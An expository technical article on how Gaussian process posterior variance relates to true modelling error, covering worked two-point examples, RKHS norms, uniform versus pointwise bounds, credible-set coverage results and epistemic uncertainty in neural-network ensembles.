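# Modelling error and epistemic variance: what a Gaussian process reports, and the assumptions that bound its true error

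## Gaussian process regression and the error it is meant to describe

Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function from a limited number of measurements. At every input x it returns a prediction μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which is small close to the measurements and larger away from them. Spatial statisticians call the method kriging. Engineers use it to learn, for instance, how a robot arm responds to commands when every trial takes time and wears the arm. The standard textbook is *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, by Rasmussen and Williams (2006).

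The formula for σ(x), the square root of the variance, does not include the true function. People often read σ(x) as an error bar that gives the likely size of the mistake in μ(x), but whether they are right depends on that function.

*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) describes control methods in which an engineer designs a controller that works for every system within a stated error of the prediction. The safety guarantee no longer holds if the real system lies outside that range. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) discusses safe optimisation, in which an algorithm tries only settings whose predicted value, minus an error bound, stays above a safety threshold. If the bound is too small, the algorithm may try a setting that damages a robot or harms a patient.

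### The unknown function, the data and the kernel

Let f be a function that assigns a real number to each input x. Nobody knows f, but someone has measured it at n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and obtained

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is measurement noise with mean zero. To predict f anywhere else, the model needs a rule that connects the values of f at different inputs, and the kernel k(x, x') supplies it. A large value of k(x, x') means that f(x) and f(x') should be close to each other; a value near zero means that knowing one gives almost no information about the other.

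A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x') = s² exp(−(x − x')²/(2ℓ²)). The amplitude s sets the typical magnitude of f, and the length scale ℓ sets how far the influence of a measurement reaches. Both are hyperparameters, meaning model settings that someone has to choose. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization* (2026) describes the usual routine of picking the values that make the observed data most probable under the model, then holding them fixed when computing error bounds.

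A function k of two inputs can serve as a kernel only if the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is nonnegative for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ. This is because k is used as a covariance, so the sum is the variance of c₁f(x₁) + … + cₙf(xₙ), and a variance cannot be negative. The same double sum is used below to measure the size of a function.

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with the kernel as covariance. It serves as the prior, describing f before any data arrive. With mean zero and the squared-exponential kernel exp(−(x − x')²), each value f(x) has a standard normal distribution, and the correlation between two values is 0.37 when their inputs are one unit apart and about 0.0001 when they are three units apart. The kernel also determines how smooth the random functions are. Kanagawa, Hennig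 and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that draws from a squared-exponential prior have derivatives of every order, while Matérn kernels, another common family, give draws of limited smoothness.

### The posterior mean and variance

Conditioning the prior on the data yields another Gaussian process, the posterior. With prior mean zero, its mean and variance at an input x are

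μ(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ **k**(x).

Here **y** is the list of observed values, **k**(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured input, K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, which may differ from the variance of the real noise.

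μ(x) is a weighted sum of the observations, with weights (K + λI)⁻¹**k**(x). The factor **k**(x) gives more weight to measurements near x. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap. Two measurements taken almost side by side carry nearly the same information, so they share the weight that one of them would have had alone. With λ = 0 the curve passes through every data point. A positive λ shrinks the weights, so the curve no longer has to do so.

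In the formula for σ²(x), the term k(x, x) is the prior variance at x, before any data. The subtracted term is the amount by which the measurements reduce that variance. Far from all data, **k**(x) is close to zero, so the prediction is close to the prior mean and its variance is close to the full prior variance. At a measured input with λ = 0, the subtracted term equals the prior variance, so σ(x) = 0.

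Garnett's textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* gives the posterior standard deviation at x after one exact measurement as the prior standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the measured value and the value at x. A perfectly correlated measurement reduces the standard deviation to zero, and an uncorrelated one leaves it unchanged. The measured value affects only the posterior mean.

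### A worked example with two observations

This example uses the kernel k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²), the squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and length scale 1/√2. Two noise-free measurements of f, at x = 0 and x = 2, both give y = 0. We apply the formulas at x = 1, halfway between them.

The prediction point lies one unit from each measurement, so both entries of **k**(1) are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368. The two measurements lie two units apart, so K has ones on the diagonal and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 off it. With exact observations, λ = 0.

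By symmetry the two weights share a common value w, which solves w + 0.018w = 0.368. This gives w ≈ 0.361. The posterior mean is

μ(1) = 0.361 × 0 + 0.361 × 0 = 0.

For the variance, each measurement contributes 0.368 × 0.361 ≈ 0.133 to the subtracted term, and so

σ²(1) = 1 − 2e⁻²/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 1 − 0.266 = 0.734, and σ(1) ≈ 0.857.

One measurement alone would have left a variance of 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.865. The usual 95% interval, μ ± 1.96σ, runs from −1.68 to 1.68 at x = 1, compared with −1.96 to 1.96 before any data. Two perfect measurements, each one unit away, have narrowed it by only 14%. This depends on the kernel, and with a longer length scale the same two measurements would have narrowed the interval much more.

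### Modelling error, noise and epistemic variance

The modelling error at x is the difference between the truth and the prediction,

e(x) = f(x) − μ(x).

*Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization* uses this definition, and bounds on the error limit its absolute value. In the worked example μ(1) = 0, so the error at x = 1 is f(1). In the control literature, "model error" can mean something else. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), it is the gap between an engineer's physical model and the real system. The Gaussian process has to learn that gap, and the modelling error e(x) is the error in its estimate of the gap.

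Noise is a separate matter. A new measurement at x differs from the prediction by

y − μ(x) = e(x) + ε,

so the discrepancy that an experimenter sees mixes the modelling error with the noise of that one measurement. Aleatoric uncertainty is the name for the ε part. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual contrast: aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible, whereas more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty. A thousand repeated measurements at x would pin down f(x) closely, yet the next measurement would scatter as widely as before.

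Models that report both kinds usually split the variance of a predicted observation into two terms. For a model with uncertain parameters θ, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, write the split as the average over θ of the noise variance, plus the variance over θ of the predicted mean. The second term is the epistemic variance. For a Gaussian process with constant noise, the two terms are λ and σ²(x). In an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, the epistemic variance is the variance of the members' predictions. In the worked example λ = 0, so the whole of the 0.734 is epistemic variance.

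*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds several competing definitions of "epistemic uncertainty" in the machine learning literature, some of which confuse the uncertainty that unlimited new data would remove with an estimate of it made from finite data. Jiménez and colleagues take epistemic uncertainty to be the expected deviation from the truth, which includes any systematic bias, and they argue that the usual estimates leave the bias out. Epistemic variance is narrower. It measures how far predictions spread around their own average, so it can be small when the modelling error, which is a distance from f, is large, and vice versa.

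### The size and roughness of a function

Many error bounds rest on an assumption about how large and how rough f is, and they measure both with the kernel. Start from finite sums of kernels,

g(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ),

where the centres x₁, …, xₙ can be any inputs and the coefficients aᵢ can be negative. The squared norm of such a function is

‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k consists of all these finite sums and their limits in this norm. The number ‖g‖ is the RKHS norm of g.

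Two functions built from the worked example's kernel show what it measures. Both use centres at 0 and 0.5, and the kernel value between these centres is e⁻⁰·²⁵ ≈ 0.779.

The smooth function is 0.562k(x, 0) + 0.562k(x, 0.5). It equals 1 at both centres and has a single gentle hump. Its squared norm is 0.562² × (2 + 2 × 0.779) ≈ 1.12, so its norm is about 1.06.

The rough function is 4.52k(x, 0) − 4.52k(x, 0.5), which drops from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 0.5. Its squared norm is 4.52² × (2 − 2 × 0.779) ≈ 9.04, so its norm is about 3.01. Some of the increase comes from height, because the curve overshoots to about ±1.86 on either side of the drop, and the rest comes from changing direction so quickly. Squeezing the same drop into a distance of 0.1 raises the norm to 14.2.

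For Matérn kernels, the RKHS norm measures roughness almost directly. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, for suitable smoothness settings, the squared norm matches, up to constant factors, the summed squares of the function and its derivatives up to a certain order, integrated over the inputs. The squared-exponential kernel is stricter because its RKHS contains only functions with derivatives of every order, so a function with a corner, such as |x|, has no finite norm.

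The norm also limits how large a function's values can be, since |g(x)| ≤ ‖g‖√k(x, x) for every function g in the space. If k(x, x) = 1, a function of norm 3 stays between −3 and 3 everywhere. Assuming ‖f‖ ≤ B for a known number B therefore restricts f at every input, including those where nobody has measured it.

The posterior mean μ also belongs to this space, because it is a finite sum of kernels centred on the data. With exact observations, it is the function of smallest norm that passes through all of them, which in the worked example is the zero function. With noisy observations, μ minimises the squared misfit to the data plus λ times its own squared norm, so it fits the data less closely but is smoother.

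### What a bound on the error can promise

Most bounds in use have the form |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x), where β scales the standard deviation to give a claimed limit on the error. Two such bounds can look identical on a plot but provide different guarantees.

A pointwise bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ at one input that someone has chosen in advance. A uniform bound holds with that probability at all inputs at once. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, write the two side by side:

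pointwise: for every x, P(|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

uniform: P(|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) for every x) ≥ 1 − δ.

The only change is where "for every x" stands, but it affects how wide the intervals must be. At ten inputs, each at least three units from the others and from the data in the worked example, the function values are practically independent under the prior. Each 95% interval contains its value with probability 0.95, but all ten do so with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. To bring the joint probability back to 95%, the intervals have to widen from 1.96σ to about 2.80σ. Multiplying probabilities no longer works over a continuous range, which has infinitely many inputs. Teutsch and colleagues handle the noise there by proving a bound on a finite grid and then limiting how much can change between grid points. A controlled system needs a uniform bound because nobody can list beforehand the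 states it will pass through. Safe optimisation also needs the bound to hold at every step as new data come in.

The probability P can also be defined in two ways. In the Bayesian setting, f itself is random. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, treat the data as noisy observations of a function drawn from the Gaussian process prior, so a bound with 95% probability may fail for 5% of such draws. In the frequentist setting, f is fixed and the probability concerns the noise. If the experiment were repeated on the same system with fresh noise each time, the bound would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. Fiedler and colleagues argue that robust control requires the frequentist kind, because an engineer has to keep one particular machine safe. Coverage, the share of repetitions in which an interval contains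 the true value, therefore means little unless we know whether each repetition draws a new f or only new noise.

In the worked example, under the Bayesian reading, f(1) lies between −1.68 and 1.68 for 95% of the functions drawn from the prior that pass through both data points. Under the frequentist reading, f is fixed and the observations contain no noise, so repeating the experiment returns the same two zeros, and f(1) is inside the interval either every time or never. A frequentist guarantee at x = 1 must therefore come entirely from an assumption about f, such as a known B or a limit on how fast f can change.

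## What the posterior variance measures

### The observed values do not enter the formula

With the kernel and its parameters fixed, σ²(x) depends on the measured inputs but not on the observations **y**, which appear only in the formula for μ(x). An engineer who has chosen the inputs can therefore compute σ(x) before taking any measurements, and use it to plan where a new measurement would reduce the variance most.

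It also means that an unexpected observation leaves σ(x) unchanged. Suppose the two measurements in the worked example had returned 0 and 8. Under a prior with standard deviation 1, a value of 8 is next to impossible, and most people would conclude the kernel was wrong. But σ(1) would still be 0.857. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, call this clearly undesirable, since two wildly different functions measured at the same inputs get intervals of the same width.

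### σ² as an average squared error

So what does σ²(x) measure, if it ignores the observed values? Let F be a random function drawn from the prior, and let Yᵢ = F(xᵢ) + εᵢ be its noisy measurements, with noise variance λ. Predict F(x) by a weighted sum of the measurements, with any weights **w**. Averaged over both the random function and the noise, the squared error is

E[(F(x) − **w**ᵀ**Y**)²] = k(x, x) − 2**w**ᵀ**k**(x) + **w**ᵀ(K + λI)**w**.

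The first term is the variance of F(x), the last is the variance of the weighted sum, and the middle one is minus twice the covariance between them. Now put in the weights that the Gaussian process uses, **w** = (K + λI)⁻¹**k**(x). The last term becomes **w**ᵀ**k**(x), which cancels half of the middle term and leaves

k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹**k**(x) = σ²(x).

The posterior variance is therefore the mean squared error of the prediction, averaged over functions drawn from the prior and over the noise. No other weights give a smaller average, because changing the weights by **v** adds **v**ᵀ(K + λI)**v**, which is never negative.

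The same algebra explains why the posterior variance does not depend on **y**. The covariance between the error F(x) − **w**ᵀ**Y** and the measurements is **k**(x) − (K + λI)**w**, which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so if the function comes from the prior, the observed values carry no information about the size of the error. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that this independence comes from assuming a correct model, that the model is usually wrong in practice, and that the resulting intervals can then have the wrong width.

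### When the prior is right

If f is a draw from the prior and the noise is normal with variance λ, then e(x)/σ(x) has a standard normal distribution whatever the observations are. So at any input chosen in advance, μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x) is the shortest interval that contains f(x) with 95% probability, given the data. Under these assumptions, σ(x) is the right measure of error at a single input, and an extra safety factor would make the interval wider than necessary.

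The assumption that the true function is a draw from the prior sometimes has a concrete meaning. If a factory builds thousands of robot arms to one design and estimates the kernel from the arms it has already tested, the next arm's response is something like a draw from a known population. The 95% interval at a given input then contains the true response for 95% of arms, which the factory could check. A one-off machine has no such population, and its prior is a description that somebody chose.

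### Two functions behind the same data

An average of 0.734 is compatible with zero error for one function and a very large error for another. Both are possible in the worked example, where the two exact measurements, at x = 0 and x = 2, were both 0.

One function that fits these data is f = 0. The prediction is also zero everywhere, so the error at x = 1 is 0.

To build a very different one, start with the kernel centred on x = 1 and subtract enough of the kernels centred on the data to bring it to zero there:

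r(x) = k(x, 1) − 0.361k(x, 0) − 0.361k(x, 2).

The coefficient 0.361 is the weight from the earlier calculation. At x = 0 this gives 0.368 − 0.361 × 1.018 = 0, and by symmetry r(2) = 0 as well. At x = 1 it gives 1 − 2 × 0.361 × 0.368 = 0.734, the same number as σ²(1). The double sum for the squared RKHS norm, with coefficients 1, −0.361 and −0.361, also comes to 0.734, so ‖r‖ = 0.857. Multiplying r by 5/0.857 ≈ 5.835 produces a function of norm 5:

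f(x) = 5.835k(x, 1) − 2.108k(x, 0) − 2.108k(x, 2).

This function passes through both data points. Between them it rises to 5.835 × 0.734 ≈ 4.28, and just outside them it dips to about −1.03 on each side. It has derivatives of every order, so lack of smoothness is not a reason to reject it.

Since the data are the same, the model is the same: μ(1) = 0 and σ(1) ≈ 0.857 for both functions. The interval of two standard deviations runs from −1.71 to 1.71. It contains the zero function's value and misses the other by a wide margin, with an error of 4.28, or five standard deviations. (That it is exactly five follows from another property of noise-free data: σ(x) is also the largest error at x among functions of norm at most 1.)

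This is consistent with the proof, because under the posterior, f(1) lies five or more standard deviations from zero with a probability of about one in 1.7 million, so functions like this one contribute almost nothing to the average. That probability comes from the kernel's amplitude of 1 and its length scale, not from the data. With an amplitude of 5, the same two measurements would give σ(1) ≈ 4.28, and the tall function would lie one standard deviation from the prediction.

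### Smoothing bias and noise

With noisy measurements the prediction is still a weighted sum, and the error splits into two parts:

e(x) = [f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢf(xᵢ)] − Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ.

The part in square brackets is the smoothing bias, b(x). It is the error that would remain if the measurements were exact but the weights stayed the same. For a given function and given inputs, repeating the experiment does not change it. Because the prediction blends neighbouring values and pulls them towards the prior mean, the bias tends to flatten peaks and fill in valleys.

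The rest of the error is the sum of the observation noise weighted by wᵢ. It changes with every repetition and averages to zero. If λ is the true noise variance, this sum has variance λΣwᵢ², so for a fixed f the mean squared error over repetitions is b(x)² + λΣwᵢ².

How does this compare with σ²(x)? Averaging b(x)² over functions drawn from the prior gives k(x, x) − 2**w**ᵀ**k**(x) + **w**ᵀK**w**, which simplifies to σ²(x) − λΣwᵢ². Hence

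σ²(x) = (prior average of b(x)²) + λΣwᵢ².

If λ is correct, the noise term is correct for every f, so any gap between σ²(x) and the true mean squared error comes from the bias term, which is correct only on average over the prior. Teutsch and colleagues separate the same two terms to bound each separately.

Suppose someone measures f four times at x = 0, where the noise variance and the prior variance are both 1. Each measurement gets a weight of 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2, so the prediction is 0.8 times the average measurement. The posterior variance σ²(0) is also 0.2. The bias is 0.2f(0), and the noise term has variance 4 × 0.2² = 0.16. The table gives the mean squared error and the coverage of the 95% interval over repeated noise, for four possible values of f(0).

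| True value f(0) | Bias | Mean squared error | σ²(0) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 76% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.16 | 0.20 | 38% |

Coverage is exactly 95% when averaged over values of f(0) drawn from the standard normal prior. It is much lower when f(0) is unusually large, and the reported variance does not show this. The second row, where the two variances agree, illustrates a general result in *Posterior Contraction Rates for Matérn Gaussian Processes on Riemannian Manifolds* (2023): σ²(x) equals the largest mean squared error over functions of norm at most 1.

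After 100 measurements at x = 0, the coverage for f(0) = 5 rises to 92%, because the bias shrinks faster than the noise term. This case is easy because there is only one unknown number and every measurement is of that number. When the unknown is a whole function, the bias does not always shrink faster than the noise term.

### How the observations enter through fitted parameters

The usual routine of fitting the kernel's parameters to the data brings **y** back in. It maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the observations. The logarithm of this density is

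log p(**y**) = −½**y**ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹**y** − ½ log det(K + λI) − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term penalises kernels under which the observed values would be surprising, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to produce almost any values. After the fit, σ(x) does depend on **y**, but only through a few parameters that all inputs share.

The worked example shows how this can go wrong. Both observations are zero, so the first term is zero for every kernel and only the second matters. Raising the length scale from 0.71 to 2 lowers the determinant of K from almost 1 to 0.63, which raises the log likelihood by 0.23. It also cuts σ(1) from 0.857 to 0.17. As the length scale grows further, the likelihood increases without limit and σ(1) goes to zero. Fitting the amplitude instead has the same effect, since the best amplitude is zero. Either way, the interval at x = 1 shrinks to the value 0, which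 is correct if f = 0 but wrong by 4.28 for the function of norm 5. Two zeros are an extreme data set, but the mechanism is general. The fit favours a kernel under which the simplest explanation of the data is typical, and the intervals then leave little room for anything less simple.

When only the amplitude is fitted and the data are exact, the fitted amplitude equals ‖μ‖/√n, where μ is the posterior mean and the norm is the RKHS norm of the kernel with amplitude 1. The posterior mean has the smallest norm of all functions through the data, so ‖μ‖ ≤ ‖f‖ whenever f belongs to the RKHS. For such an f, the fitted amplitude therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Karvonen and colleagues use the formula to show that, also for such an f, the ratio of the true error to the fitted standard deviation can grow no faster than √n as data accumulate, provided the data always include some point where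 f is not zero.

They also treat functions too rough to lie in the RKHS, for Matérn and similar kernels. Write α for the smoothness order of the kernel's RKHS, β for the lower smoothness order of f, and d for the number of input dimensions. If the inputs are evenly spread, f vanishes near the boundary and its smoothness is exactly β, then with a fitted amplitude the ratio still grows no faster than about √n, up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed amplitude, the corresponding bound, which they state for integrals of f, grows as n^((α−β)/d). For α = 4, β = 2, d = 1 and n = 100, the bound is 10 with a fitted amplitude and 10,000 with a fixed one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting the amplitude therefore offers real protection against intervals that are too narrow. Both bounds are upper limits, and the paper's simulations suggest that the true growth is slower. For functions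 much smoother than the kernel implies, the intervals become too wide instead.

Fitting the length scale is harder to analyse. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, prove the first results for the squared-exponential kernel and a fixed function, with exact data in one dimension. If f belongs to the RKHS for some length scale ℓ, the fitted length scale eventually stays at or above any value below ℓ. If f is band-limited (it contains no frequencies above some cut-off), the fitted length scale grows without limit as the number of points n increases, at least as fast as a constant times √(log n). Pramanick and Karvonen note that too long a length scale produces overconfident intervals, but their theorem does not show that this happens for band-limited functions. Such functions belong to the RKHS for every ℓ, so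 a growing length scale may be correct. The guaranteed growth is also very slow, since going from 100 points to 10,000 raises √(log n) by a factor of only 1.4.

### When credible sets cover a fixed function

A credible set is a region that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, usually 95%. Statisticians have studied how often such a set contains a fixed function when only the noise is random. Much of the theory uses an idealised form of regression called the white noise model. In this model, f is a sum of waves of rising frequency with coefficients θ₁, θ₂, …, and each coefficient is observed with independent noise of variance 1/n. The credible set is a ball around the posterior mean, so the results concern the error over the whole function rather than at a single input.

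Take a prior that gives θᵢ a variance of i^(−1−2α), where a larger α means smoother functions, and suppose that the true coefficients have size i^(−1/2−β). The posterior mean keeps roughly the first I = n^(1/(1+2α)) coefficients and shrinks the rest towards zero. A rough calculation then compares bias and spread:

- the squared bias is about the sum of θᵢ² beyond I, which is of order I^(−2β);
- the posterior variance is about 1/n for each of the first I coefficients, which adds up to I/n = I^(−2α).

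Their ratio is I^(2(α−β)). If the prior is smoother than the truth, it grows without limit and the credible set becomes far too small. With α = 2, β = 1 and n = 100,000, I is 10 and the bias is about ten times the posterior spread. If the prior is rougher than the truth, the bias becomes negligible and coverage is good, but the estimate is worse than it could be. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, report the same pattern from earlier work, including cases where coverage is zero.

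Szabó and colleagues prove that fitting α by marginal likelihood, the natural step when β is unknown, fails for some functions. In their counterexample, the coefficients have the expected size except in ever longer stretches where they are exactly zero. At a given noise level, only the coefficients up to some frequency are visible above the noise. When that frequency falls at the end of one of these stretches, the visible part looks smoother than the whole function, so the fitted α is too high and the credible set is too narrow. Coverage tends to zero along a sequence of growing sample sizes.

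However, they prove that credible sets enlarged by a suitable constant factor have coverage tending to 1 for functions that satisfy what they call the polished tail condition. This condition requires that, for every sufficiently high frequency N, the sum Σθᵢ² over all coefficients beyond N is at most a constant times the sum over the block from N to ρN, for a fixed ρ. The coefficients that can be estimated from the data must therefore be a fair guide to the size of those that cannot. The enlarged sets are conservative, since their coverage tends to 1, and the enlargement factor depends on constants in the condition that a user would not know.

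Szabó and colleagues argue that the bad functions are rare, partly because almost every draw from any of their priors has a polished tail. That argument will reassure someone who already believes the prior more than someone who doubts it. A machine with a slow main response and a faint high-frequency resonance would have coefficients with such a gap, and the credible sets for its response could be too narrow until there were enough data to reveal the resonance.

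The squared-exponential kernel does much worse. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study a close approximation to it in the white noise model. Its prior variances fall exponentially with frequency, at a rate set by a parameter a, which is larger for shorter length scales. They fit a by marginal likelihood and consider functions with θᵢ² between two fixed multiples of i^(−1−2β). These functions have no gaps and satisfy the polished tail condition, but coverage still tends to zero for all of them, even if the user widens the credible set by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n). The fitted a is too small, so the model smooths too much. For functions whose coefficients fall exponentially at a fast enough rate, which suits this prior, a constant widening factor brings coverage to 1.

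Hadji and Szabó also simulated ordinary regression with the standard squared-exponential kernel, fitting its parameters by marginal likelihood and repeating each experiment 100 times. At x = 0.75, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 92% to 98% of runs. At x = 0.25, coverage fell from 84% with 100 observations to 57% with 1,000. Coverage was close to zero at the function's highest point, where oversmoothing should do the most harm. The researchers tried two remedies, multiplying either the interval's width or the fitted a by log n.

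| Method | Coverage at the peak, n = 100 | Coverage at the peak, n = 1,000 | Average width, n = 100 | Average width, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 1% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Width × log n | 96% | 100% | 1.82 | 1.25 |
| Fitted a × log n | 35% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.43 |

With the standard fit, ten times as much data cut the width by more than half but did not improve coverage at the peak. Widening the intervals by a factor of log n corrected the coverage, but made them 4.6 times as wide at n = 100 and 6.9 times as wide at n = 1,000. Adjusting *a* widened them much less. In the white noise model, Hadji and Szabó prove that this adjustment, together with a large enough constant widening factor, brings coverage to 1 for the same gap-free functions. Without that factor, the adjusted intervals in the simulation still missed the peak in 45% to 65% of runs, depending on the sample size.

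## Bias in other learned models and what held-out data can show

In a Gaussian process, σ²(x) accounts for smoothing bias only on average over the prior, so the error for one particular function can be much larger than σ(x). Neural networks have the same weakness and add some sources of error that a Gaussian process lacks.

Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks are two common ways to get an epistemic variance from neural networks. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data, starting from different random weights. A Bayesian neural network has a prior distribution over the weights and takes the variance of the predictions under the posterior. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples of the weights, the Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around one good set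 of weights, and variational inference fits some other simple distribution. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during prediction and records how much the output changes. None of these calculations includes the true function f.

### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose someone collects a fresh data set, trains a network on it, takes one new measurement y at x, and repeats all of this many times. The prediction f̂(x) differs each time. Let f̄(x) be its average. Then

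y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f̂(x)].

Squaring and averaging removes the cross terms, because the new noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the training data, and because f̄(x) − f̂(x) averages to zero. What remains is

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = v(x) + b(x)² + Var[f̂(x)],

where v(x) is the noise variance at x and b(x) = f(x) − f̄(x) is the bias. Jiménez and colleagues state this decomposition for a broad family of loss functions that also covers classification. By their definition, the last two terms are both epistemic.

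They trace epistemic uncertainty to five sources, two of which make up the bias. Approximation error is the gap between f and the best predictor in the model class, such as the best straight line through a curve. Estimation bias is the further gap between that best predictor and the average trained one. It comes from finite data and from regularisation, meaning any technique that favours simpler fits, such as stopping training early.

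The variance also has two parts. Data uncertainty is the variation between predictors trained on different data sets, and procedural uncertainty is the variation due to random starting weights and the order of the training data. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel has no procedural uncertainty, because the same data always give the same prediction. The formula leaves out the remaining source, distribution shift, because it assumes that new observations come from the same process as the training data.

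A large network can approximate almost any function, so its approximation error is often small. Jiménez and colleagues argue that estimation bias deserves more attention, because training a network on finite data always requires some regularisation. Regularisation lowers the variance and raises the bias, so it can make a model look more certain without making it more accurate.

### A deep ensemble on a function with a difficult region

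Jiménez and colleagues tested these ideas on

f(x) = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) for x between 0 and 1,

with normal noise of standard deviation x². To the right of x = 0.4, the function falls smoothly from 0.91 to 0.13, but the noise is heavy. To the left there is little noise, but f oscillates faster and faster as x approaches zero, with six full oscillations between 0 and 0.1. The inputs come from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which puts only about 3% of them in that interval. A training set of 500 points therefore has around 15 there, or two or three per oscillation.

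The ensemble had ten networks, each of which output a mean and a noise variance. On the left, its prediction was badly wrong, but the epistemic variance stayed low because the networks gave similar predictions. They had learned from the same few points with the same regularisation, so they made much the same mistake. The epistemic variance also fell as the training set grew from 50 to 500 points, even where the prediction was still wrong.

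The ensemble did report a large uncertainty on the left, but labelled it as noise. This follows from the training loss, which at each input is the average of

(y − f̂(x))²/(2v̂(x)) + ½ log v̂(x),

where v̂(x) is the network's estimate of the noise variance. For a given prediction f̂(x), the loss is smallest when v̂(x) equals the mean squared residual, that is, when

v̂(x) = v(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))².

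The noise estimate therefore includes the squared modelling error. If a network fits a flat line through a sine wave of height 1, its mean squared error is 0.5, and it will estimate a noise standard deviation of about 0.71. In the test problem, the true value at x = 0.1 is 0.01.

The total variance may still be about right for predicting a new observation, but the wrong label can lead to bad decisions. More data would help most on the left, but an engineer choosing where to measure next would see heavy noise and little epistemic variance there, and would conclude that further measurements would be wasted.

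The experiments also covered Bayesian networks and a sparse Gaussian process, an approximation that needs less computation. The table gives averages over the test inputs and reports the square root of the epistemic variance, so that it has the same units as the bias.

| Model | Reported std. dev., n = 100 | Bias, n = 100 | Reported std. dev., n = 500 | Bias, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
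| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Variational inference | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian process | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

For the Gaussian process, the bias was about twice the reported standard deviation at both sample sizes. The Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead overstated the uncertainty. With 100 observations, the Laplace standard deviation was about as large as the full range of f. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the function. They advise users to treat a reported epistemic variance as a lower limit on the reducible uncertainty, but it can also be far too high, as it was for these two methods.

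The deep ensemble underestimated even the variance. The researchers trained ten networks on each of 20 fresh data sets of 100 points, and the variance across all 200 networks averaged 0.041, compared with the ensemble's estimate of 0.007. The ensemble's members all learn from one data set, so their disagreement cannot measure how much the prediction would change with another. The gap was smaller on records of New York taxi trips, where the ensemble's estimate was 0.0083 against 0.0129.

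### Epistemic calibration in classification

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, is more optimistic. Hoarau studies two-class classification, where y is 0 or 1 and each member of an ensemble predicts the probability that y = 1. The ensemble is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, for example, 70% of all inputs with a mean prediction of 0.7 have y = 1. Epistemic calibration is stricter because the percentage must match the mean prediction within every group of inputs that receive the same full set of member predictions.

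The two members of an ensemble might predict 0.5 and 0.9 for some inputs and both predict 0.7 for others, so the mean is 0.7 in both cases. Ordinary calibration requires 70% positives across the two groups of inputs combined, whereas epistemic calibration requires 70% in each group.

It follows almost immediately that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread of the predictions gives no information about y beyond what the mean gives. Hoarau calls this an impossibility theorem. Every group with a mean of 0.7 contains 70% positives whatever its spread, so learning the spread does not change the forecast. Hoarau concludes that the spread of such a model cannot encode bias, and presents this as complementary to the position of Jiménez and colleagues.

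There is an equivalent definition in terms of variance. Let r be the share of positives in a group and p̄ the mean prediction there. The average squared distance between the members' predictions and r is

(r − p̄)² + (variance of the predictions),

which equals the reported variance exactly when r = p̄. In this sense, the variance of an epistemically calibrated model matches its squared error.

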